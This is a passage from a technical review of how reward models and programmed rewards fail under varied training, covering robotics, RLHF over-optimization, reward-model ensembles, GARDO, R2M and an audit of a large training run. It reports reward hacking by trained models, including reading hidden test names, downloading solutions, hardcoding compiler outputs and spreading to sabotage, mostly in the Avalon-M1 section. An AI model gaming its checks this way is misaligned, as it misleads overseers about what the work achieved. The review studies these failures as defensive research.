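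Amin and colleagues also give a bound on the error that the translation introduces. If the learned reward changes by at most $L$ times the dissimilarity between two situations, then

$$\big|\tilde r(\xi) - \hat r(\xi)\big| \;\le\; L\sum_t \big(1 - K_t\big)$$

where $K_t$, between 0 and 1, is the similarity between the new situation at step $t$ and its translation. The bound compares the translated score with the score that the same reward model would have given the new scene directly. It says nothing about the true reward, and the direct score may be arbitrary for new objects, which is the reason for translating them in the first place.

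The method also depends on inferring the person's aim correctly. If GPT-4o inferred that the person wanted painting supplies instead of art supplies, it would treat modelling clay as a distractor in every kitchen and classroom. The reward would then have the same error in every setting, and randomized training could not average it out. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose the wrong level of generality, and that the method cannot yet express doubt or decline to answer. In their experiments, they also gave it the names of the objects, which a robot would have to work out from its camera.

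These results also don't show what a policy would learn, because the tests only ranked pairs of trajectories or chose among four ready-made ones, and no policy trained against the translated reward. A high share of correctly ranked pairs is the same kind of evidence as Robometer's AUROC of 0.850. To find out whether GIFT's remaining mistakes are harmless, someone would have to train a policy on its scores and count how often the robot packs the wrong object.

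## Language models: training experiments and a report from a large training run

A language model's environment consists of the prompt, the tools it can call, and the files and web services behind those tools. Engineers widen the training conditions by adding prompts on new subjects, altering the tools, or adding collections of tasks. The reward can come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons, or from a program that checks the output, for example by running code the model wrote against tests. A programmed check can also be wrong, but its errors come from how somebody wrote it, not from limited data. Much of the evidence on widened conditions comes from training with programmed rewards, so it applies only indirectly to learned ones.

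### How outputs drift when the prompts stay the same

A reward model for language scores text that the policy writes, so its inputs can become unfamiliar even if nobody changes the prompts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the reward model becomes inaccurate as training makes the policy's responses less like the starting model's responses that people compared. The scores keep rising, but the behaviour no longer matches what people prefer. In terms of the coverage proofs, the factor for responses grows while the factor for prompts stays at 1.

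Researchers call this *reward over-optimization*, and the standard early study is Gao and colleagues (2022). As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes it, training can increasingly favour outputs that a reward model scores highly while an independent measure of quality declines. The same thing can happen without training. In a production system that the paper cites, changing only the instructions raised the pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

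More comparisons of the starting model's responses might not prevent the drift. Suppose people like medium-length answers best, and a very simple reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If the starting model writes mostly short and medium answers, the comparisons favour "longer is better", however many there are. Training then pushes the policy towards long answers, where that rule is wrong.

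Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the old comparisons. Each one counts for more if the current policy is more likely to write its responses than the starting model was. Once the policy in the example writes mostly medium and long answers, the few old comparisons between those lengths dominate, and the rule changes to "shorter is better". Ackermann and colleagues report a more accurate reward model and a better final policy, with no new labels or samples. But reweighting can only use existing comparisons, so if the starting model never wrote a long answer, the old data can't show that people dislike long answers.

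### More prompts under the same reward system

A clean test of prompt variety would change only the range of subjects and keep the reward model, the number of prompts and the amount of training fixed. The closest published experiment appears to be ByteDance's, in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added five million prompts, mainly on mathematics, coding, instruction-following and creative writing, to an initial one million. Performance did not improve. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then gradually fell.

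Programs scored answers where they could, for example by running code. For other answers, a reward model compared the policy's response with a reference. The reference was a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several earlier responses for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant the response and the reference were equally good.

About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which suggested that the policy's responses were better than the references. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse. The policy had learned to use wording patterns that raised the score, and these were more frequent and severe in higher-scoring responses.

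These patterns inflated scores across several kinds of task, so they look like a shared error, which extra prompts would not average out. Extra prompts may not help much with environment-specific errors either, because a language model reads the whole prompt and can usually tell a poem from a maths problem. If the reward model overrates a trick only in poems, the policy can learn to use it only there. But in practice models carry habits from one kind of prompt to another, so some averaging is still possible.

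Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added these to the original million. They also began training with coding, where the programs that grade answers are hard to exploit, and added mathematics and other subjects later. With both changes, models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters did better than with the original prompts alone. In one comparison, the overall score rose by 1.1 points.

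A low score here means the policy does worse than the reference, so this selection resembles the regret-seeking methods from the maze experiments. It drops prompts where the policy already exploits the reward model, as those methods probably would. It may keep prompts where the reward model has an error that the policy does not yet exploit.

The experiment is suggestive but has several confounds. Adding prompts changed the quantity and the mix of subjects as well as the variety, and the later improvement combined prompt selection with a new training order. The results still show that using six times as many prompts can fail to help when many of the rewards are wrong.

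### Randomizing the tools that an agent uses

*AgentRobustBench* tested randomized training for tool use by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with a published method. In some runs, altered examples replaced the ordinary training examples. Some had typing errors or reworded requests ("observation" perturbations), and others had duplicate or redundant tools ("action" perturbations).

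A third kind, the "reward" perturbation, changes what the model reads about the cost and speed of similar tools. For example, a wrong tool might have a name ending in "Fast" or "Budget" although its description lists a higher cost. The perturbation does not change the training reward, which is a program that gives up to 1 point for a correctly formatted call and up to 3 for choosing the right tool and parameters.

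| Training examples | Accuracy on reward perturbations |
|---|---|
| Clean examples only (the published model) | 18.8% |
| Observation and action perturbations | 23.0% |
| Observation, action and reward perturbations | 30.3% |
| All three kinds, with the full training set | 31.2% |

The two middle rows are the best comparison, because both runs used 1,881 distinct examples and the same number of training steps. Including reward perturbations raised accuracy by 7.3 points. The gain of 4.2 points over the published model has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.8, but that model's training data also contained more distinct examples. The interval covers uncertainty from the choice of test cases, not from variation between training runs. Even the model in the last row was less than half as accurate on these cases as on ordinary ones, where it scored 64.3%.

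Some of the benefit of training with the full set of perturbations carried over to temporary tool errors, such as timeouts, which the training did not include. These errors lowered that model's accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 points for the published model, which had not trained on them either. The model trained with perturbations gave up less often after an error, which explains part of the difference.

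These results resemble those from mazes. Choosing the tool with the best-sounding name and choosing the tool whose description fits usually lead to the same choice, but reward perturbations create cases where they differ. The gain was larger when training included such cases. Some of the test cases are debatable. For a question about the capital of Brazil, one case accepts only an added tool named "cou_info.cap" and marks the original "country_info.capital" as wrong.

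The training program had a record of the correct tool for each altered example, so the experiment does not directly test a learned reward. If a reward model had also given higher scores to efficient-sounding names, the same examples would have trained the policy to choose by name.

### Randomizing the reward model

Since a language model can read its whole prompt, engineers who want errors to average out need to randomize something that it cannot see. One candidate is the reward model itself. They fit several reward models, starting each from different random weights or using a different sample of the comparisons. Training then draws one of these models at random to score each response, or uses their average score. For a given policy, both give the same expected return:

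$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_{\hat r_k}(\pi) = J_{\bar r}(\pi), \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat r_k$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is one of the $K$ reward models in the ensemble and $\bar r$ is their average. Drawing a model at random is domain randomization in which the reward model is the randomized setting. The policy does not observe which model will score a response, so it cannot adapt the response to that model's errors.

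Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble score a good answer 0.7, and a bad answer should score 0.3. If one model mistakenly scores the bad answer 1.0 and the others score it correctly, the bad answer's average is 0.44 and the good answer still ranks higher. If all five make the same mistake, the average is 1.0 and the ensemble is no better than a single model.

Training also searches through many possible responses, including those where several models are wrong together. Suppose there are 1,000 equally good responses, and each model's scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single reward model's highest score will be about 1.30 too high. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors reduces this to 0.58. If half the variance of the errors is common to all the models, averaging five reduces it only to 1.00, and even infinitely many would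 reduce it only to 0.92.

The models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they often start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons. If the people who made those comparisons tended to favour long answers, every model would learn that preference. Even separately developed reward models can share an error. In the drawer experiment, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both made wrong-drawer failures more common by almost the same amount, so averaging their scores would probably not have helped.

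*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study whose title includes the claim that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". One would expect this if the models share some errors but not others.

### Penalizing outputs only when their rewards look doubtful

Engineers can also use disagreement between reward models as a warning without training on their average score. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this in *GARDO*, a method for text-to-image models. The usual KL penalty holds back every change from the starting model, good or bad. The reweighting formula from the drawer experiment implies that a high score does harm only if it is undeserved, so GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose scores look suspicious.

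The policy trains on one score, called the proxy. Two other models, Aesthetic and ImageReward, also rate each image, but only to check the proxy. For each of the three, the computer works out what share of the other images in the batch this image beats. The measure of doubt is

$$U(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \frac{w_1(x) + w_2(x)}{2}$$

where each $w$ is one of those shares. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the two checks, its doubt is 0.70. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the most doubt. An image that the checks rate higher than the proxy does is never suspicious, which makes sense because over-scoring is what attracts the policy.

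In addition, GARDO periodically replaces the reference model in the penalty with a copy of the current policy, so that an outdated reference does not hold training back. It also gives extra weight to good images that differ from others generated for the same prompt.

He et al. tested GARDO with two proxies. One measured how accurately an image displayed the requested text, and the other whether it contained the right objects in the right arrangement. They then rated the images with HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences that was not used in training.

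| Method | Text score | HPSv3 after text training | Arrangement score | HPSv3 after arrangement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Light penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Without a penalty, the proxy scores rose and the images got worse. A light penalty on every image preserved image quality but slowed the rise in proxy scores. GARDO reached the higher proxy scores with much less loss of quality, although its HPSv3 score on the arrangement task was still below the starting model's. Part of GARDO's benefit on that task came from the extra weight for unusual images, without which HPSv3 was 8.61.

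The researchers also combined the three ratings into one reward, with 80% of the weight on the text score and 10% on each check. Text accuracy then improved much more slowly. When the checks were used only as a warning, the policy could train at full speed on the proxy.

A penalty on every image can also prevent the policy from learning anything far from the starting model. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained policies on prompts for one to nine objects and tested whether they could draw exactly ten. The starting model succeeded 1% of the time, and a policy trained with a strong penalty on every image succeeded 9% of the time. The success rate was 28% after training without a penalty and 38% after training with GARDO.

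These errors were relatively easy to detect because both proxies were fixed measurements that ignored most of what makes a picture good, and the two checking models measured some of what was missing. If the proxy were a learned preference model and the checking models were trained on similar data, all three might overrate the same images, and GARDO would not detect the error. Replacing the reference model is also risky, because once the policy has learned an exploit, the next reference model includes it and the penalty discourages the policy from unlearning it.

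### Updating the reward model as the policy moves

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the main reward model at every training step, whereas the methods described so far leave it unchanged or refit it to old comparisons. Their method, R2M, also lets the reward model use the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes a response. In their tests, pairs of responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels, especially in the deeper layers.

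At each step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. A small added network combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's own representation of each response, and the reward model scores the result. At first, all the weight is on the reward model's representation, and the weight on the hidden states gradually increases. After the policy's update, R2M adjusts the added network and the final scoring layer to widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores for each prompt, and leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged.

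The next table compares this with two simpler alternatives. The dialogue figures are for LLaMA3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts win rates for answer length. The summarization figures are for a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarized forum posts.

| Training | Dialogue win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels, without hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
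| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The third row shows that updating a reward model on its own rankings does not reliably help, since it improved dialogue slightly but made the summaries considerably worse. R2M helped in both tasks. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the dialogue win rate fell to 25.4%, so the hidden states did contribute something. In the LLaMA3 experiment, the reward model's accuracy also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from GPT-4. The answers became shorter, which is encouraging because policies commonly exploit a reward model by writing longer answers.

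These are impressive gains for a method that uses no new human labels, but the lack of new labels is also its main weakness. If the highest-scoring response to a prompt is an exploit, R2M labels it the winner and trains the reward model to favour it more strongly. The policy's hidden states may help the reward model generalize from what it has already learned, but they cannot provide evidence that people dislike something new.

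The theory in the paper also promises less than the experiments suggest. Huang and colleagues bound the error of an ordinary reward model by $C + L\,\Delta D$, where $\Delta D$ measures how far the policy has shifted and $L$ is a constant. With R2M, the bound is

$$\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C + L\,\Delta D$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the hidden states are more useful. R2M can reduce the first term, but the term for the policy's shift is the same in both bounds.

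GARDO and R2M also treat small differences in score in opposite ways. A common training method scores several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. If the scores are almost equal, that division turns tiny differences into strong training signals. In GARDO, He and colleagues found that omitting the division slightly reduced the damage to image quality. R2M instead adds a term that widens the gaps between scores, because near-equal scores give the policy little to learn from.

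If a reward model consistently scores one type of response slightly too high, widening the gaps strengthens this small error. Huang and colleagues argue that widening the gaps is safe because random noise favours no particular response on average, but their argument does not cover systematic errors like this one.

### What one developer found in 147 environments

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the largest recent account of wrong rewards in varied training. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, including software engineering, finance, mathematics and games. Copies of the model worked in teams of up to nine that shared one reward. During the run, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

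Every one to three days, they searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 attempts for signs that the model had tried to read the grading files, for downloads from code-hosting sites, and for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the work from the three best attempts in each environment to see what it did. The table lists the main kinds of reward fault. A repository can appear in more than one row.

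| Fault | Repositories fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment revealed the answer | 60 | Feedback on failed code listed the names of the hidden tests |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 | Printing "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score |
| The model delegated work it was supposed to do | 15 | A server supposedly written in Rust ran a Python program |
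| The model could recover the solution | 14 | In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, the solution was still on another branch |
| The reward was badly designed | 11 | Losing play could earn as much as winning play |
| The model could store the answers | 2 | A compiler contained a table of expected outputs |

Many fixes dealt with crashes, incorrect grading or impossible tasks, so the total of 305 is not a count of exploits. For example, 49 repositories needed fixes for failures that ended an attempt early.

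Many of the exploits depended on details of a single environment. In one set of coding tasks, the developers removed the solution from the version history, and the model then downloaded it from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The model did this even though downloading a solution would be useless in most of the other 146 environments. A model that can tell which task it has can use a different exploit in each one, as the earlier deduction about recognizable environments predicts.

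The environment for the compiler in the last row already used a form of randomization. To catch compilers that had memorized the answers, it tested them on altered copies of the public programs, with different variable names and spacing. One agent ignored the names and spacing and looked up what remained in a table. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. When the developers also changed how numbers were written in the programs and added redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues write that only newly generated programs would fix the problem completely. As with friction and the wrong drawer, variety discourages an exploit only if it changes something the exploit depends on.

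Avalon-M1's method of choosing training tasks might also have favoured faulty rewards. It sampled environments more often when their average reward was changing quickly, and preferred tasks where the attempts differed most in reward. An exploit that is starting to spread can cause both patterns. If rewards in an environment rose fast enough to add 0.2 to its measure of progress, the method would sample it about seven times as often. The audit does not show whether exploits attracted extra training.

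A fault in one environment can also affect behaviour in others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a setting where they could cheat a programmed reward, then tested them on other coding problems. The models still cheated on harder problems, but less often, perhaps because cheating was more difficult there. Zarov and colleagues cite similar work from 2025, in which reward exploits learned in coding environments led to broader misbehaviour, including sabotage. Repairing an environment is therefore worthwhile even if its exploits seem to work only there.

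Many of Avalon-M1's rewards were programmed checks, such as hidden tests and trading returns, although another language model graded some tasks against written criteria. Programmed checks are easier to repair than learned rewards. Once the developers understood how an exploit worked, they could hide a file, block a website or change a scoring rule. Correcting a reward model usually requires new data and may change its scores in other cases.

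The audit is also the developers' account of their own system. They repaired the environments while the model was training, and there was no matching run with fewer environments or without the repairs. More environments would give a model more faults to find, even if the variety made it less likely to exploit each one. The number of fixes also depends on how hard the developers looked and whether exploits left recognizable traces. An exploit that resembled honest work and earned an ordinary score could have escaped all their checks.
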